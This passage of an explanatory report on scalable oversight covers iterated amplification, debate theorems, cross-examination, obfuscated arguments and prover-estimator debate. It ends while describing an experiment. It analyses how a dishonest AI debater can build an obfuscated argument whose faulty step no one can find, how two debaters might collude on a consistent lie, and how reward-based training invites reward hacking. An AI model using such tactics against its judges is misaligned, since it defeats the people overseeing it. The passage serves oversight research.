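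If $H$ corrects two thirds of the wrong replies, $c$ falls to 1 and the error rate at the top of the four-level tree is 5%. If $H$ corrects nine in ten, $c$ is 0.3 and the rate levels off at about 1.4%, however deep the tree is. $H$ has to correct a larger share of wrong replies when each question is split into more subquestions. With ten subquestions per question, $H$ has to correct more than nine in ten to stop errors from growing with depth.

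Some checks follow from the question itself. In the shortest-path task, $H$ asks for the first step of the route and looks up whether that point is next to the starting point. If it isn't, $H$ returns a question mark instead of passing on a bad distance.

Another option is to ask several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small language model, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If each call is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting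 all $s$ steps right is

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}$$

For the tree of 121 questions with a 1% error rate per question, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of no errors from 30% to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

They had supplied the split and the winning strategy in advance, so this tested carrying out a plan rather than finding one. Their voting also counted only exact matches, which works for a move in a puzzle but not for a summary or a policy recommendation, where two good answers rarely have the same wording.

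Even here, errors were not fully independent. Some moves went wrong much more often than the average error rate predicted, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which tended to come from faulty reasoning. As with DeepSeek's repeated checks, extra votes cannot remove a mistake that most voters share, whether the voters are model calls or people.

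### Questions that resist splitting

Recent work on language models suggests that splitting a task helps when its parts are separate. *Pride and Prejudice* and the Ebert reviews are hard to split because the meaning of one passage depends on others. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that grows between two characters through details that are each too small to include in a chapter summary.

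*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models, from a very small one to a leading commercial one. They all scored the same on the parts of tasks that could be split, but stronger models did better on the one task that could not be split. The method uses ordinary code for everything that has a fixed procedure, so it mainly helps with questions that people already know how to break up.

On other tasks, information is lost each time one worker hands over to the next. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment with PlanCraft, a planning task whose steps must happen in order. Dividing the work among several agents lowered performance by 39% to 70%, depending on how they were organised. A single agent remembers what it has done and why, while a new one has to reconstruct this from a message. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found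 a similar loss when one small model planned actions on a computer and another stage carried them out. The plans were sometimes incomplete or in a form the second stage could not read.

Splitting a problem can also be unnecessary. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A method that plans subtasks and solves them one by one got 92.3% right, while a single pass of step-by-step reasoning got 93.2% right and processed about a sixth as much text.

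Tests with people taking part matter more for amplification. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answer them. People answered the roughly one-fifth of parts where the model's confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. This reverses the roles in amplification, where the person does the splitting and combining.

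The researchers tried it on 191 questions on which the model had little confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that need a web search and by 25 on questions about long texts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points, though the participants were not scientists. The 191 questions came from eight sources, so each of these figures depends on only a few answers. Across the full test set, the best combination of people and model beat the model alone by 0.2 or 0.3 points (the paper gives both figures), which is too little to distinguish from chance.

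Splitting did not help on three sets of questions about whether someone, often an AI system, was acting deceptively. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People could therefore answer every subtask correctly and still miss the deception. Checking or voting on the answers would not have fixed this, because the error was in how the model split the question.

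### Whether distillation preserves the behaviour

If people split a question well and catch the errors, the amplified system's answer comes with a tree of small steps, and someone who doubts a claim can trace it back to its source. Distillation discards the tree. $X$ learns the final answer and, as Christiano and colleagues point out, may reach it in a completely different way. They count this as an advantage because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its pieces separately. In that case, though, the tree shows how the training answer was produced but doesn't explain how $X$ reached its own.

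In the 2018 experiments, $X$ was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, but it was accurate enough to support the next level when the test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions. The experiments did not show how closely $X$ would match the amplified system on unfamiliar questions. Even within training, developers have to choose the mix of questions carefully so that it includes the subquestions $H$ will ask. Otherwise, $H$ will rely on $X$ for the kinds of questions on which $X$ has had the least training.

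Developers can compare the amplified system's answers with those of $X$ on a random sample of questions. If the answers agree on all 300 questions in a sample, developers can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of such questions. This is weak evidence about rare cases, or about kinds of question that the sample leaves out.

Researchers could also skip distillation and run the whole tree each time, as Wu and colleagues did to summarise books. People can then inspect the tree, but splitting questions three ways over four rounds means answering 121 questions instead of one. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the full loop, in which people split open-ended questions and a model learns from the combined answers over several rounds. How well distillation works outside toy problems is therefore still largely a matter of argument.

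Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, developers would distil the amplified system by using it to build a reward and training $X$ to maximise that reward, rather than by having $X$ imitate answers. Training on a reward brings back the incentive for reward hacking, which imitation avoids, and makes the method very similar to recursive reward modelling. Wu and colleagues used rewards because people could compare two summaries about three times as fast as they could write one. Once the model had learned from roughly 10,000 written examples, further comparisons also improved it more than further examples did.

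## Debate: the game and what has been proved about it

Amplification depends on a person, or a model imitating one, to ask useful subquestions. In debate, a rival model chooses which part of an answer the judge should examine and wins by choosing a part that is wrong. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

### The rules

The game has two models, here called A and B, and a human judge.

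1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner, for instance whichever model said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Debaters choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw, without answering its opponent's other arguments. In debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any point unanswered.

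Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. A suggests Alaska and B suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might have been sure of the wrong answer, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. If A had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, B should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

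The full case for a destination is a tree containing every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. A debate follows one path through it. If both debaters always make their strongest move, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

In training, one model can play both sides, as AlphaZero does. A reward model can predict most of the verdicts, which saves human time. After training, Irving and colleagues would let the model answer the question without a debate.

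### Finding one false number

Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers. The judge has the list but no time to add it up. Debater A answers 51,207, and Debater B gives the correct answer, 51,197.

A has to support its total by giving a total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two figures add up to 51,207. B then picks the half it thinks is wrong, and A splits that half the same way.

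| Halving | A's claims | What B disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entries 1–512 total 25,480; entries 513–1,024 total 25,727 | Entries 513–1,024 |
| 2 | Entries 513–768 total 12,904; entries 769–1,024 total 12,823 | Entries 513–768 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | Entry 731 is 57; entry 732 is 39 | Entry 731 |

The judge looks up entry 731, finds 47 and declares B the winner.

A would have been caught however it split the list, because two correct half-totals add up to a correct total, so a false total always has at least one false half. If A's total had been right, A could have given true figures throughout, and B would have ended up disputing a true entry. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Doubling the list adds only one halving, so a list of a million numbers needs 20 halvings.

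Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a very large number, and the judge tests only one number at the end. The method relies on B knowing which half is wrong. If B disputes a correct half, A can defend it truthfully and win even though it lied about the total.

### What an ideal judge can decide

Complexity theory generalizes this to polynomial-time judges, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can decide the problems in P. With a single proof from one model, it can also check "yes" answers to problems in NP.

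If both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

The proof uses the fact that every question $q$ in PSPACE can take the form of a game:

$$\exists x_1\;\forall x_2\;\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,\dots,x_n)$$

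A picks $x_1$, B picks $x_2$, and so on. $H$ is the judge's final check. The answer is "yes" if A has a first move such that, whatever B replies, A has a good next move, and so on to the end. Recursive reward modelling with one assistant corresponds to the first two steps of this pattern. Debate reaches PSPACE because the number of steps can grow with the length of the question.

For example, to find out whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns, someone would have to consider a vast number of possible games. Two perfect debaters can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to check the moves and count the score.

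Halving works for long calculations too. If A claims to know the result of a simulation with $2^{100}$ steps, 100 halvings reduce the dispute to a single step. But A and B have to know the correct state halfway through, after $2^{99}$ steps, which is far more steps than any real computer could run. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

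Dialogue models in 2018 were too weak for debates in ordinary language, so the one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. With six pixels from a debate, the true digit beat every false alternative for 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its claimed digit during the game. The debaters were search programs that could test their moves on the judge, so the experiment showed that honesty had an advantage in this game, but not that training would lead debaters to play honestly.

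### Cross-examination

Halving can fail if the debaters use vague terms. Suppose A splits the list into "the entries up to 512" and "the entries from 512 on", and counts entry 512 in both. A's total is too high, but A can defend whichever half B disputes. A judge would probably notice the overlap in a list of numbers, but could miss the same trick in an argument about fairness or risk.

Cross-examination deals with this by letting a debater question copies of its opponent separately. B can ask another copy of A which half contains entry 512. That copy has no information about which half B will dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer to the dispute, and B can show the judge any contradiction.

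Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that cross-examination is easy to do with language models, because developers can run the same model again with the earlier messages removed. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

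It also allows a simpler procedure. A writes out the whole calculation, B names one step, and the judge looks only at that step. In the example above, A would write down all 1,023 additions and B would point to one that is wrong.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power doesn't show whether the honest debater can win when computing power is limited. A dishonest model might win by making the honest one do more work than it can manage. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols, which they call doubly-efficient debate, that prevent this for certain tasks. If a task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs work on the order of $T\log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge must ask people does not grow with $T$.

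An honest A only has to carry out the task. An honest B can repeat the work and look for the first step that differs from what A wrote. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest A, because a false result must contain a wrong step, which B can find this way.

The task can include steps that call for human judgment. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, and a real person answers only when the debate comes down to one such step. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running debates without human feedback and trust A's answer unless B reports a flaw.

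One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher gives two models, A and B, a plan that includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. A excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at the study. A wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

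People's answers vary, which causes two complications. The first is that A could choose the outcome of each uncertain step to suit its conclusion. Each step might look plausible even though the overall result was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. In the newer protocol, A states a probability for each step, and copies of A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum decides the outcome of the step, and it is random as long as at least one of the copies chose its number at random.

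Small errors in the probabilities can also add up. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of 1,000 checks raises an alarm. Raising the chance of an alarm from 0 to 0.1% at each check raises the chance of a final "yes" from 0 to 63%. The theorem therefore includes a constant $K$ that measures how sensitive the result is to these errors. If no human answer changes in probability by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K\delta$. In this example, $K$ is at least 632.

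The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of $T$. Even with $K=1$, the constants printed in the protocol require the judge to estimate the disputed probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million human answers. With the different constants in the computer-checked version of the proof, a single debate gives the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and reaching 99% would take a majority vote over about 130 independent debates. The theorem shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the task, but nobody could run the protocol as written with people.

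A model can also come up with its own plan, as long as it justifies the plan in steps that a person could check in full, given enough time. This restriction is serious if powerful models reach conclusions they cannot break down into such steps. Without the restriction, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find the faulty step.

### How much the judge has to read

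Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to always reach the right verdict. The count includes bits inspected in both the question and the debate, but not anything the debaters write that the judge never looks at.

They describe a task as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one bit. For example, a gate might output 1 only if both inputs are 1.

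1. A writes down the output of every gate.
2. B writes the number of a gate whose output is wrong, or points to the final output if it contradicts A's answer.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits for a circuit with $s$ gates.
4. The judge reads the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

For any question $f$ that a circuit of size $s$ can answer, this gives

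$$DQC(f)\le \log_2 s+3$$

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs to inspect about 23 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds one more. This is close to the best possible, because a question that depends on all of its $n$ input bits requires the judge to inspect at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose bits at random and make occasional mistakes lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

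The debaters still do a lot of work, since A has to write down a million gate outputs even though the judge looks at only three. The judge can also check those three quickly only if it knows exactly what each gate should do. In a legal argument, a single step might take a page to explain and an hour to assess.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the number of inspected bits grows only logarithmically with input length for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial space (PSPACE) with some extra information fixed for each input length, and for no other problems.

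### What the theorems assume

| Result | What it shows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE | The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge makes no mistakes |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | An honest debater can win with limited work, using a number of human judgments that does not grow with the task | A person could check every step, the debaters can predict human judgments, and small changes in those judgments have little effect on the result |
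| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | The judge needs to inspect at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits | The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge knows the circuit and makes no mistakes |

The 2026 paper leaves open whether its bound holds for debaters with limited computing power or for tasks that include human value judgments. These results therefore don't establish that a real model could settle a hard policy question by showing a person 23 bits.

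The theorems also define a correct answer as the one that follows from the judge's answers to the small questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that earlier formal work treats human judgments as the standard of correctness. In the caffeine example, if most raters wrongly see a flaw in a good study, the honest debater has to predict that mistake. Debate can show what people's judgments imply, but learning with a mistaken judge is a separate problem.

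Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in checking. In their model, one AI system defends a claim, and a person rejects it as soon as a check fails. More checks make it less likely that a false claim gets through, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI system always answers well, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of surviving ten checks.

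### Does debate presuppose honesty?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They find the truthfulness requirement especially worrying.

The game is meant to produce truthfulness. The theorems show that an honest strategy exists and wins against every other strategy, without assuming that either model starts out honest. If training rewards winning and works well enough, it should lead even models with no initial tendency to tell the truth to this strategy. Not all the theorems require the models to have equal abilities, since doubly-efficient debate protects an honest model with limited computing power from an opponent with unlimited computing power.

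This reply convincingly answers the claim that the argument is circular, but it doesn't show that training will produce honest models. The theorems mostly show that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one. Against a perfect opponent, for example, a debater with a false answer loses whatever it says next, so it gains nothing by being honest in the rest of the debate.

Training may also fail to find the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Training against a pool of earlier models may prevent this, but is not guaranteed to. It is also unclear whether debaters that play well but not perfectly would be honest. Giving both models a shared reward for seeming honest could make things worse, because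 they could then cooperate on a consistent lie.

Chen and colleagues try to do without the second debater. A 1992 theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted model. The theorem requires every step to have an exact mathematical definition, so it does not apply if some steps consist of asking a person. Irving and colleagues' result still holds in that case, which is one reason to use two models.

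One of the new single-model protocols avoids the problem by checking a random sample of the human judgments. The model first commits to all the answers it used, so that it cannot change them later, and proves that its result follows from them. The judge then picks some of the answers at random and asks a person whether they are right. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 200 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 87% of the time.

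This is enough only if the result would be the same with up to 1% of the answers wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust in this way, for example by asking several people each question. But one bad clause can ruin a contract. If the contract has 10,000 clauses, 200 random checks have a 2% chance of including the bad one, whereas an opponent that has found it can point it out. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols on real tasks. They also assume that the judge has a description of the task's steps, and leave open what to do when people don't know how the task works.

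### How the three methods compare

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE, because that class can be defined through games or through questions that split into further questions. But the number of successive steps they need can differ greatly. To find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing two at a time, amplification needs ten levels of questions, while debate needs two statements. A names a destination, and B can win by naming any better one.

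Debate can also work when people cannot think of the right subquestion, because B has an incentive to find it. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the model that asks subquestions to expose errors. But basic amplification has the advantage of not rewarding models for persuading anyone.

| | Recursive reward modelling | Iterated amplification | Debate |
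|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the problem | People choose what the assistants should assess, sometimes with a model's help | A person, or a model that imitates one | The debaters, when one gives details and the other picks a part to dispute |
| What the judge sees | The output and the assistants' reports on it | One question and the answers to its subquestions | One line of argument, or a single disputed step |
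| What earns reward | A high score from a reward model trained on assisted judgments | Nothing in the basic version, where the model learns to copy the combined answer | Winning the judge's verdict |
| What it costs | Human evaluation of whole outputs, and training for the assistants at each level | Human examples of splitting and combining, and several model calls for each training answer | Human verdicts on a sample of debates, and two capable debaters that may have to write out very long arguments |

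## Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

The theorems in the previous section rely on an honest debater finding a wrong step. With an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the error.

### Debates between people about physics

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how they encountered the problem in 2020 while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the debaters knew more physics than the judges, whom the researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. This gap represented the one between a capable model and the person judging it.

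At first, dishonest debaters could get away with being evasive and ambiguous, so the researchers made the rules stricter. Each side had to state its claims explicitly, and cross-examination established what those claims meant. A debater also lost a small part of its score whenever it chose where the debate went next, so that nobody could stall by asking the same question forever.

None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had studied, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but every step looked plausible, and at the early branches of the argument it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

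If one step in a 100-step argument is false and the honest debater can't tell which, it can only challenge a step at random, with a 1% chance of exposing the error. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help. In the earlier example of the long sum, B could find the wrong half-total by adding up the entries. A debater that has to guess has a 1/2 chance of picking the right half each time, so its chance of reaching the error after seven halvings is 1 in 128.

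An honest debater still has a slight advantage, since a sound argument survives every challenge and this one survives 99%. But the judge's own mistakes can easily hide a difference that small. If the judge misjudges 5% of individual steps, whether sound or flawed, the sound argument wins 95.0% of debates and the obfuscated one 94.1%. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of debates of each kind.

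### How a debater builds one

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of these statements by the same method.

Formal logic shows why this works. Let $F$ be the false conclusion and $A$ any claim whose truth neither debater knows. The debater asserts two things:

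1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

The first assertion is wrong if $A$ is false and the second is wrong if $A$ is true, so exactly one of them is false, but someone has to settle $A$ to find out which. The debater can split each assertion again using new claims of unknown truth, which gives four statements with one false among them, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds in all. Cross-examination can't reveal where the error is, because the debater doesn't know either.

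### Why the judge can't reject them all

A judge who rejected every long argument that a single error could ruin would also reject many sound ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about their physics problems, and one had around 30 claims with less than half of it written. The largest gap between the two sides' confidence in any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

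In both situations, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists it contains an error but can't say where. Every step in the sound argument is correct, and any single step the judge checks in the obfuscated one almost certainly is too.

The honest debater could reply that its opponent would have found an error if there were one. Sometimes this is true and the judge will accept it. But mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years, so failing to find an error isn't always good evidence that there is none. The debater may also be confident because it has solved many similar problems, and it cannot turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

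Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only with arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions lacked such an argument. They also expected the problem to limit iterated amplification. There, splitting a question may produce some subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the person combining the answers may be unable to tell without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

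### A composite number with unknown factors

The clearest example comes from number theory, where it is possible to prove that a number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding any of those factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The actual remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A more reliable test of this kind, the Miller–Rabin test, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. No known method lets an ordinary computer quickly factor a number of that size if it is the product of two large random primes.

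Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn this into a debate. A dishonest debater claims that such a number $x$ is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false. But it would have to find a factor to pick out a false claim at every stage.

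Barnes and Christiano had used a similar example but doubted that it would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof of the primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find one in an argument that depends on factoring. They saw no comparable clue in the physics arguments.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by having a debater write out the whole argument. This gives up the main advantage of splitting questions during the debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written.

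### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a game in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. One model, the prover, defends an answer, while another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true. The researchers compare this to code review, where a reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a large change but can often identify risky parts and ask for more tests.

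1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
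5. After $d$ splits, a person judges the last subclaim directly.

When $k$ splits remain, the prover earns

$$r^k\,a\,(z-p)$$

Here $p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $a$ is $+1$ if the prover said $p$ was too low, $-1$ if too high and 0 if about right. To find $z$, a computer draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from the estimator's new probabilities, and $z$ is 1 if the claim follows from those answers and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, $z$ is instead the person's verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

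The prover therefore earns reward when the estimator's probability changes from one level to the next, or differs from the person's judgement at the end, provided the prover correctly predicts the direction of the difference. The factor $r$ is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. The prover also gets an opening reward of $r^{d+1}$ if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

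Now return to the false conclusion supported by 100 steps, one of them wrong. The estimator knows the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0, so the prover gets no opening reward. For the steps, it predicts that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every random draw then contains a false step, the conclusion never follows, and the estimator has not contradicted itself. (Treating the steps as independent would have been a mistake, because 100 independent steps at 99% each are all true 37% of the time.)

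The prover picks a step and says the estimator's 99% estimate is too low. If the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, the prover gains 0.01. If the step is false, the prover loses 0.99. On average the prover gains nothing, and it does no better by saying the estimate is too high, so the estimator has defeated the argument without finding the error.

This depends on the prover having no information that the estimator lacks. A prover that could identify the false step could pick it, call the 99% estimate too high and score 0.99. The proof deals with this by letting the estimator query the prover's strategy as often as it needs to. In practice, the two models would have to be very similar, or the estimator would need some other access to the prover's information.

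### The stability assumption

An honest prover also has to come out ahead, and for that its argument must not hinge on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the split $\rho$-stable if, however those changes coincide,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

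They set $r$ to $1/\rho$. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. If 8 of 12 studies are positive, two of those eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. When a random pair of the eight is wrong, the majority always disappears, but each positive study is wrong with probability only 1/4. Errors of that size can't do more damage, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has a $\rho$ of 100, because one wrong step chosen at random ruins it.

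The table gives an honest prover's average reward with $r=1/4$ and one split. In the last three rows, the estimator wrongly gives a true conclusion only a 20% chance of being true.

| Argument and estimator's behaviour | Opening reward | Reward when one split remains | Reward from the person's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 studies; honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 12 studies; lies about the conclusion, honest about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
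| 12 studies; lies about both, consistently | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |
| 100 steps that must all hold; lies about both, consistently | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.0205 |

In the example with the studies, the estimator does worse by lying than by telling the truth. To stay consistent with 20%, it has to lower its estimate for each positive study to 80%, and a person who reads one of those studies will show that the estimate was wrong. In the example with the 100 steps, it can spread the lie across all of them and still give each step 99.2%. The honest prover then gets a smaller reward than it would against an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying.

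### What the theorem guarantees

For stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer correctly, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that answers 90% of questions correctly can therefore get at most about 90% of the honest reward. At equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator plays its best reply, a prover that could have answered honestly gives correct answers to nearly all questions.

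The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even if its argument is unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. The protocol gives a low reward to both obfuscated arguments and sound but delicate ones, without teaching the judge to tell them apart. The problem that Barnes and Christiano identified therefore remains, but it affects honest provers with delicate arguments.

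The guarantee about dishonest provers establishes that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure cannot be run. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. For 12 subclaims, that factor is about 69 billion. The usual way to make an argument stable is to add more evidence, which adds subclaims and so increases the bound.

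### Arguments that fail the assumption

A mathematical proof is the standard case, since one false lemma can bring down the whole result. Legal and scientific arguments may rest on many pieces of evidence and survive the loss of a few, but one error can also overturn them when the evidence is closely balanced. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one bad paper among the 50 reverses the majority, and $\rho$ is 50.

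A prover can sometimes repair an unstable argument by giving several reasons for each step and going with the majority. As with repeated checks and votes, this works only if the reasons are independent, which the protocol cannot check. A judge who accepts such arguments needs some other assurance of independence, for safety as well as usefulness.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions fall into two groups. Debaters could support exact claims with formal proofs that a program such as Lean checks mechanically, and prover-estimator debate would handle claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They leave open whether important questions divide this way. A long engineering or policy argument may have many steps that must all hold, each involving too much human judgment for Lean to check.

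*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler game that works for the same stable arguments. Debater A splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Debater B calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and A loses at once if the sensitivity is above $\rho$. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

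If A falsely claims that most of 12 studies are positive and lists eight as positive, at least two of the eight are misreported, because at most six of the 12 can be positive. B can pick one of the eight at random and has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim. If B's chance is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, B catches A over $d$ levels with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 repeated debates would give B a 99% chance of catching A at least once.

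B does not need to know which subclaim is false or to estimate probabilities. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The result for the prover-estimator game holds only on average, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's strategy.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if debaters can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and each needs a separate judgment, being right 99% of the time takes at least 98 judgments, including any that the honest debater obtains for itself. The need for stability is therefore not specific to one protocol. To handle delicate arguments with few judgments, debaters would need some other way to know which steps human judges are likely to reject, but all the theory so far treats human judgment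 as a black box.

### Training language models on the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge at the end of the debate, and Guan and Hou took a majority vote over several checks to reduce errors.

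Training ran for up to 100 rounds. It updated the estimator after every round to reduce the squared difference between the estimator's probabilities and the commercial models' verdicts. It updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth round, so at most 20 times. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator adapts to a prover whose strategy stays fixed.

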